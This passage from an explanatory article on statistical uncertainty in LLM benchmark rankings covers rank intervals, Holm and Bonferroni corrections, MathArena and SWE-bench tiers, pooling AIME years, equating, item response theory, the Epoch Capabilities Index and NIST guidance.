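A model's true place is its rank by true accuracy. Its rank interval is the range of true places consistent with the data. A tester can build this interval from the paired tests described earlier.

1. Test every pair of models, using their results on the same questions.
2. Correct for the number of tests. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences.
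3. For each model, count how many others are significantly better (*b*) and how many are significantly worse (*w*).
4. With *N* models, the interval runs from place *b* + 1 to place *N* − *w*.

In a ranking of ten models, a model that is significantly worse than one other and significantly better than five has a rank interval of 2 to 5. A model that does not differ significantly from any other has an interval of 1 to 10.

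Two models' rank intervals can overlap even when one model is significantly better than the other. If A is significantly better than C, but neither differs significantly from B, the data support a partial order in which A is above C and B could be above, between or below them. A numbered list cannot show that B's position is unresolved while the order of A and C is known.

### MathArena's first intervals

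The first version of *MathArena* gives rank intervals for 15 models, based on 143 questions from four competitions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each have an interval of 1 to 3. The other 12 intervals each cover one to three places, which looks precise.

The intervals were much wider on the AIME alone, where the table included 34 models. The interval was 1st to 4th for o4-mini, 1st to 5th for o3 and 1st to 7th for Gemini. In the middle of the table, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could have ranked anywhere from 16th to 26th.

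Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The paper describes testing each pair at the chosen significance level and counting the results, with no correction for the number of pairs. If 15 models were equally good, the correct interval for each would be 1 to 15. With uncorrected tests, the interval for any one model would leave out at least one rank about 35% of the time, rather than 5%. The tests also treat repeated attempts at a question as separate questions, which narrows the intervals further.

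Correcting for multiple comparisons could blur the boundary below the top three. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 86.2%, and the fourth model, Grok 3 Mini, averaged 79.9%. Under Wang's rule that question noise and attempt noise are equal, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors if the models' chances of answering each question correctly have a correlation of 0.5, and 3.0 if it is 0.8. Both exceed the 1.96 required by an uncorrected test but fall short of the roughly 3.5 required by a Bonferroni correction for all 105 pairs. With that correction, the interval for Gemini's rank might extend below third place.

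There was much less data for USAMO 2025, with ten models and six proof problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8.1 and 10.1 points out of 42, and the other seven scored between 0.9 and 2.0. *MathArena* reports that only Gemini and o3 were in the top three with 95% confidence and that the bottom seven were indistinguishable.

For new problems of the same kind, the evidence is weaker. A permutation test that swaps all of a problem's results together can reach a p-value below 0.05 only if the models differ on at least six problems. On this six-problem exam, one model would therefore have to beat another on every problem, and none did. Gemini scored five times as many points as DeepSeek-R1, but they differed on only three problems, which gives a p-value of 0.25. The gap is probably real, since many of the scores were close to zero, but this test cannot establish it with only six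 problems.

### One model's place or the whole ranking?

A 95% rank interval can have marginal or simultaneous coverage. Marginal coverage means that the interval for one model chosen in advance has at least a 95% chance of containing that model's true rank. Simultaneous coverage means there is at least a 95% chance that every model's interval contains its true rank.

The difference comes from which tests the correction counts. In a table of ten models, one model's interval needs nine tests in each direction, and the 5% error rate is split between the two ends, so the strictest threshold for a one-directional test is 0.025 / 9 = 0.0028. The whole ranking needs all 90 one-directional tests, so its strictest threshold is 0.05 / 90 = 0.00056. On a single run of the AIME, meeting these thresholds takes a lead of at least nine questions for one model's interval and at least 11 for the whole ranking.

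A company that wants to know where its own model stands can use the first kind. Anyone who picks out a model after seeing the table, such as the winner, needs the second kind, because marginal intervals don't account for that choice. In a table of 20 models with 95% marginal intervals, up to one interval will be wrong on average, and an interval that shows a surprising result is more likely than most to be wrong.

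### Which source of luck does the interval include?

The length of a rank interval, like that of an error bar on a score, depends on what the tester treats as a random sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, by the statisticians Bitya Neuhof and Yuval Benjamini, shows this with 15 models that answered MMLU questions from 57 subjects in 100 wordings of the prompt. To make the subjects comparable, they drew 100 questions from each.

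Treating every combination of subject, question and wording as a separate observation gave each model 570,000 results and an interval for its rank that covered exactly one place. Treating the 100 wordings as the sample gave much the same result. Averaging each subject's results and treating the 57 subjects as the sample produced overlapping intervals, and three models could each have been fourth. Each model's average score was the same in all three analyses. Only the intervals from the analysis by subject apply to subjects that the test did not include.

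On a yearly exam, the questions correspond to the subjects, and repeated attempts correspond to the wordings. A rank interval that accounts only for variation between repeated attempts therefore applies to that exam alone.

A second paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), predicts a range for a model's rank on a new task. It first builds a rank interval for each task, then sorts the model's lower limits and its upper limits across the tasks and cuts off a chosen share at each end. Unlike an interval for an average, this range doesn't keep shrinking as tasks are added, because a model may really be better at some tasks than at others.

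They tried this on MMLU, using 47 subjects to predict the ranks on ten others. The settings guaranteed only 45% coverage, and the average coverage met that target for every model. A stronger guarantee needs many tasks. If each exam year counted as one task, three years of the AIME could also guarantee only 45% coverage. Guaranteeing 90%, with the same 5% allowance for errors within each year, would take at least 39 years of exams.

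Rankings can also depend on what people ask. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, studied ten models using a set of about 140,000 human votes between pairs of answers. They gave each model *i* a strength θᵢ that depends on the type of prompt, and the probability that people prefer model *j* to model *i* is

1 / (1 + e^(θᵢ − θⱼ))

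They calculated intervals for the differences in strength between models, then counted each model's clear wins and losses to get its rank interval. The table shows the estimated rank and 95% interval for two models on two mixtures of prompt types.

| Model | Complex coding prompts | Creative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 2 (1 to 3) | 9 (4 to 10) |
| Grok-4 | 10 (10 only) | 1 (1 only) |

An overall ranking would hide these reversals. But the 95% coverage applies to each interval separately, and the paper reports 100 intervals for single prompt types, so about five could be wrong. Readers should have less than 95% confidence in its most striking example, Grok-4's certain first place on prompts tagged "specificity".

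Avelar Menendez and colleagues computed simultaneous intervals for the ranks of five older models and let the ranking vary with prompt length. One version of GPT-4 was clearly first on prompts shorter than 240 tokens. On prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, every model's interval ran from first to fifth place.

### Do corrections hide real differences?

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. If an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a particular gap, a Bonferroni correction for the 45 pairs among ten models lowers that chance to about 32%. Restoring it to 80% takes 2.1 times as many questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the same factor for 40 pairs. For ten models on 30 questions, with ten attempts at each question, the correction raises the smallest detectable difference from 17 points to about 26 under the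 assumptions of the previous section.

The correction mainly affects close pairs. Of that study's 40 pairs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ten had gaps of 2 to 5 points, and the correction raised the number of unresolved pairs among them from four to six. Of the 17 pairs with gaps of 5 to 15 points, 16 remained resolved, as did every pair with a larger gap.

On some tests, almost all the gaps between models remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine models on about 160 tasks, and 34 of the 36 gaps remained significant. The other two were gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points between models ranked next to each other. Neuhof and Benjamini also applied Holm's correction to 45 models on Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. About half of the rank intervals were the same as the site's own, and the others were wider, usually by only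 a place or two.

*APEX-Accounting* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false claims among the significant results to 5%. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are stricter because they limit the chance of making any false claim. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for finding promising models to test again, but it is not strict enough for rank intervals, because a single false claim can make an interval miss a model's true rank.

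A tester can also avoid most of the loss by planning fewer comparisons. A developer who decides in advance to compare a new model only with its predecessor makes one comparison and needs no correction. Comparing only neighbours in the finished table still needs a correction, because the scores determine which models are neighbours. Chandrahas therefore corrected for all 36 pairs in the MMLU comparison, although the paper highlights only the eight neighbouring ones. Three of those eight gaps were not significant.

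Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone choosing between two equally priced models can reasonably take the one with the higher score, whatever the p-value, because a wrong choice between close models does little harm. A company that advertises its model as the best of ten is making nine comparisons and should have evidence for all of them.

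### Tiers and the chance of coming first

A leaderboard can use tiers instead of individual ranks, grouping models that its data cannot separate. Xu and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 models and 500 programming tasks. They started at the top and added models to the first tier as long as all their rank intervals shared at least one place. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, each with a rank interval of 1 to 6, and the first tier contained 13 models.

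The size of a tier depends on the chosen level of confidence. The first tier has 13 models with 80% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. Models in the same tier are not necessarily equally good, and those on either side of a boundary may be almost identical.

Another option is to publish how often each model would come first on a new set of tasks. To estimate this, Xu and colleagues redrew the tasks 5,000 times and ranked the models each time. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third model, 0.4 points behind, in 26.4%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each model is truly the best, since ten identical models would each come first about 10% of the time.

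Ordinary bootstrapping is an unreliable way to measure the uncertainty in a ranking. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrapped 95% rank intervals had 98% coverage when no models were truly tied, but only 66% when some were. Two equally good models almost never get exactly the same score, so one is ahead by chance in the original results, and every redraw starts from those results.

Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing fewer tasks each time, 268 instead of 500, so that small leads count for less against the noise. By the same rule, a 30-question exam would draw 21 questions each time. The mathematical justification assumes many tasks, and Xu and colleagues warn that the method can overcorrect a score when the gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

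They also use the redraws to correct the top score. In each redraw, they measure how far the winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full set of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, this correction lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that test rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

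## Can several years and several exams be combined into one measure?

The simplest way to lengthen a short exam is to combine it with others. Vals AI pools AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 into one test of 60 questions. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* pools 45 questions from three unofficial papers, one from 2024 and two from 2025. Students in OTIS, an olympiad training programme, wrote these papers to imitate the AIME.

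Suppose a tester pools *Y* exam years with *n* questions each, and averages over enough attempts to make attempt noise negligible. Then

variance of the pooled score = τ²/*Y* + *s*²/(*nY*)

Here τ² is the variance of the year effect, and *s*² is the variance between questions within a year. Adding questions from the same year reduces only the second term, while adding years reduces both. The table uses τ = 3.5 points, estimated from students' averages, and *s*² = 1/12, from Miller's example. All errors are in percentage points.

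| Exams pooled | Error from year effects | Error from questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of 30 questions | 3.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Two years of 30 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Five years of 30 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Ten years of 30 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| One year of 300 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Combining ten years of ordinary exams gives about half the standard error of a single year's exam with the same total number of questions. Even with unlimited questions, the single year's standard error would not fall below 3.5 points.

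When two models take the same exams, τ describes how much the gap between their scores changes from year to year, apart from question noise.

Two exam years are too few to estimate τ. Suppose a model scores 80% one year and 74% the next. The average is 77%, and the difference between the scores gives a standard error of 3 points. But a standard error estimated from two scores is so unreliable that a 95% interval has to extend 12.7 standard errors, or 38 points, to either side. The multiplier falls to 2.8 with five years and 2.3 with ten. A tester with only two or three years has to take τ from another source, such as students' results.

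### What pooling costs

The extra years are usually older, so models are more likely to have been trained on their questions. Suppose this contamination raises a model's score by *c* points on every exam except the newest. The average of two years is then *c*/2 points too high, and the average of five is 0.8*c* too high. Given this bias and the standard errors in the table, averaging two years gives a more accurate score than the newest year alone only if *c* is below about 9 points, and averaging five years does so only if *c* is below about 7.

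The first MathArena paper estimated that most models scored 10% to 20% too high on AIME 2024. If those are percentage points, the newest year alone would give a better estimate of a model's accuracy than several years pooled. Pooling does less harm to a comparison of two models of the same age, because the bias cancels if contamination helped both equally.

A plain average also misleads when models have taken different exams. The 33 small models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested scored 7.2 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. If a leaderboard averaged whatever results it had for each model, a typical model with only a 2024 score would appear 3.6 points better than an equally good one that had taken both exams.

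### How exams for people link the years

Organisers of human exams have the same problem, because each year's candidates take a different edition. They can make scores from different editions comparable with a statistical adjustment called equating, but only if the editions have something in common.

*Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, describes a design in which two groups of candidates answer a shared set of anchor questions. Suppose last year's candidates averaged 60% on the anchors and 55% on the rest of the exam, and this year's averaged 65% and 50%. This year's group did 5 points better on the anchors but 5 points worse on the rest, so the rest of this year's exam was about 10 points harder. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, notes that this design assumes the anchors account for all the difference in ability between the groups.

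The anchors are a limited set of questions, and a different set would give a slightly different adjustment. The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, uses common questions to link each round to earlier ones. To allow for this uncertainty, it includes a "link error" when it tests whether results have changed. It also warns that a change of emphasis in the test can affect the trend.

The AIME cannot easily use anchors. Its old questions and answers are public, so repeating one would reward candidates who had studied past papers.

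AI models allow a different solution because each model can take all the exams, which *Educational Measurement* calls the single-group design. This design is awkward with people, who may tire or learn something from the first exam. Wang points out that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, whereas a model can answer the same question afresh many times. A model can therefore take past AIMEs in any order, as long as its developer still makes it available.

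The models that take both exams then serve the same purpose as anchor questions. Using the results of Hochlehnert and colleagues, a tester could estimate the AIME 2024 score of a model that took only AIME 2025 by adding 7.2 points. But this would give S1.1-7B an estimate of 28.2%, when it actually scored 19.0%, and LIMR an estimate of 15.0%, when it actually scored 30.7%. A fixed adjustment can also produce impossible scores, since it would turn 97% into 104%.

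### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory avoids impossible scores by estimating ability and difficulty on a separate scale, then converting them into probabilities. In a common version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination *a* determines how steeply that chance rises with ability.

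Suppose models A and B took different 30-question exams, and model C took both.

| Model | Exam 1 | Exam 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22 right | Not taken |
| B | Not taken | 18 right |
| C | 15 right | 8 right |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let *a* be 1 and let all the questions on an exam be equally hard. Rearranging the formula gives θ = *b* + ln(right answers / wrong answers).

1. Only differences between ability and difficulty matter, so we can set the difficulty of exam 1 to 0. C answered half its questions correctly, so C's ability is also 0.
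2. On exam 2, C had 8 right and 22 wrong. The difficulty of exam 2 is therefore 0 − ln(8/22) = 1.01.
3. A's ability is 0 + ln(22/8) = 1.01.
4. B's ability is 1.01 + ln(18/12) = 1.42.

B comes out ahead, although A scored 13 points higher. The formula predicts that B would get 24 right on exam 1, where A got 22, and that A would get 15 right on exam 2, where B got 18.

This lead is far from certain. The standard error of ln(right / wrong) is about √(1/right + 1/wrong). Combining the four scores gives a standard error of 0.78 for the difference in ability, nearly twice the estimated lead of 0.41. Half of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from using C alone to link the exams. If 20 models like C had taken both exams, the standard error would fall to 0.57.

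A model with a perfect score cannot be used to link exams this way, because ln(30/0) is infinite. Practical methods add a prior or a penalty to keep such estimates finite, but a perfect score still shows only that the model's ability is well above the exam's difficulty.

### Predicting results on tests a model has not taken

Dekoninck and colleagues use item response theory because running every model on every MathArena test would cost too much. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination. Retired tests also contribute to these estimates, although they do not count towards the final score.

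That score, called expected performance, is an average over the 373 questions in active use. It uses a model's actual results where they exist and predictions for questions the model has not attempted. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 has no complete result on ArXivLean, the hardest active test, in which models write proofs that a computer checks. DeepSeek averaged about 46% on the other 320 questions. Its expected performance is 40.5%, which implies a prediction of about 9% for ArXivLean. Without that prediction, DeepSeek would have a higher score because it missed the hardest test.

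The team checked the predictions by withholding one model's results on one test, refitting everything and comparing the prediction with the actual score. Over 258 such cases, the average error was 5.5 points. An error of that size on ArXivLean would change DeepSeek's overall score by only 0.8 points, because the test supplies 53 of the 373 questions. If a model had attempted only half the questions, the same error on the rest would change its score by 2.8 points, which is also the gap between first and second place.

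| Model | Expected performance | 95% interval | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.6% | 78.2% to 83.0% | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8% | 73.4% to 82.2% | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.6% | 71.7% to 79.4% | 2 to 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | 72.7% to 78.0% | 3 to 7 |

These simulated intervals depend on the fitted model being correct. They leave out both question noise and the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tests. When the team removed one family of tests at a time, seven of the top ten models always stayed in the top ten, but one of the seven moved by six places. None of the four ranges in the table is that wide.

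In another check, giving all questions the same discrimination produced a ranking that correlated at 0.99 with the original. This suggests that the overall ranking does not depend much on letting discrimination vary between questions, although the order at the top still might.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

MathArena's method follows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many subjects besides mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible model-test pairs. The index uses the formula above, but with one difficulty and one slope for each whole test, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Its published data include scores on the OTIS mock AIME.

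Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two tests of equal difficulty. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply but is less useful for comparing models far above or below that level.

Ho and colleagues compared the actual scores with those their fitted model implied. On tests with more than 40 scores, the average *R*² was 0.81, so the fitted model accounted for about 81% of the variation. This is a weaker check than MathArena's predictions of withheld results, because the model had been fitted to these same scores. They also compared the index with a separate measure of ability, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and found an *R*² of 0.85.

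The first version's error bars showed how far a model's estimated ability could move before the fitting error rose by 5%. They had no stated coverage, so readers could not treat them as 95% intervals. The current version uses a Bayesian model and publishes 90% credible intervals. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, these are about 16% shorter than 95% intervals. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

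The original index could give a short exam too much influence, because its fitting method gave a score from 45 questions the same weight as one from thousands. The current version estimates a separate noise level for each test, so a noisier test should count for less. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight. Entering three years of AIME as separate tests would similarly triple the influence of AIME-style questions.

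### One number for several skills

Both systems give each model a single ability value. If discrimination is positive, the formula predicts that the model with the higher ability is more likely to succeed on every question, so it cannot describe two models that are each better at different things.

In MathArena's results, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro rank in opposite orders on two tests. Averaged over the three active editions of ArXivMath, Gemini scored 84% and Kimi 59%. On BrokenArXiv, where models are asked to prove false claims and get credit for recognising that the claims are false, Gemini scored 48% and Kimi 62%. The order was the same in all three editions of each test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gemini has the higher expected performance, 62.1% against 54.3%, but a reader who saw only those figures would not learn that Kimi is better at rejecting false claims.

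Ho and colleagues found similar patterns. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues accept the simplification of using one number because it still predicts most scores well. This simplification is probably more reasonable for several years of the AIME than for 38 tests in different subjects, although even AIME questions vary in topic.

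### When noise hides the difficulty of questions

Item response theory has had mixed results with language models. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues tested an earlier proposal to use it to shorten tests to 100 well-chosen questions. They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and measured how much their scores varied. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 10,042 questions, the standard deviation was 0.21 points on the full test and 2.06 on the short one.

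Most of that increase probably came from having fewer questions. By the usual square-root rule, 100 questions chosen at random would give a standard deviation of about 0.21 × √(10,042 / 100) = 2.1 points. Careful selection barely improved on that for this test. It helped somewhat more on ARC-C, a science test, where the standard deviation was 1.80 points and the same calculation gives 2.7.

Among 70 models, the short tests also ranked up to 12% of pairs in the opposite order from the full test. These reversals were more common among the better models. Madaan and colleagues concluded that such short tests can estimate an average score but are risky for comparing models.

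Wang cites these findings and suggests attempt noise as one reason for them. If a strong model fails a question that weaker models solve, the question may be faulty or the strong model may have been unlucky, and a tester with only a few noisy answers cannot tell which.

As a rough calculation, suppose ten models each attempt a question once, with an even chance of success. If *a* is 1 and we know the models' abilities, the standard error of the question's difficulty is 2/√10 = 0.63. An error of that size could make a 50% chance look like 65%. Over 30 questions, independent errors would largely average out, leaving a standard error of 0.12 for the exam's average difficulty. Random variation between attempts is therefore a greater obstacle to selecting individual questions than to linking whole exams.

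### Official guidance

NIST has addressed these issues in two documents. The first is a draft guide to automated testing of language models, on which NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends publishing confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond what a test was meant to cover.

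The second document, the report by Keller and colleagues, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal an AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, as in item response theory with *a* set to 1. The difficulties follow a bell curve, which represents the wider population of questions.

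NIST applied the approach to 22 AI models on three tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the mixed model's estimates of general accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, some of which the tester can check.

Mixed models can also show where the noise in a test comes from. The AI models tested averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables and one about logical arguments. Results for the tables varied more from question to question, so adding questions would be especially useful there. For the arguments, where results varied more between attempts at the same question, it would be especially useful to add attempts.

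For the AIME, a tester could add the year effect to the same equation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − question difficulty − year effect

The fitted model would estimate τ along with its other parameters, and its intervals could allow for a new exam year as well as new questions. But with only two or three years of results, the estimate of τ would depend heavily on the tester's prior.
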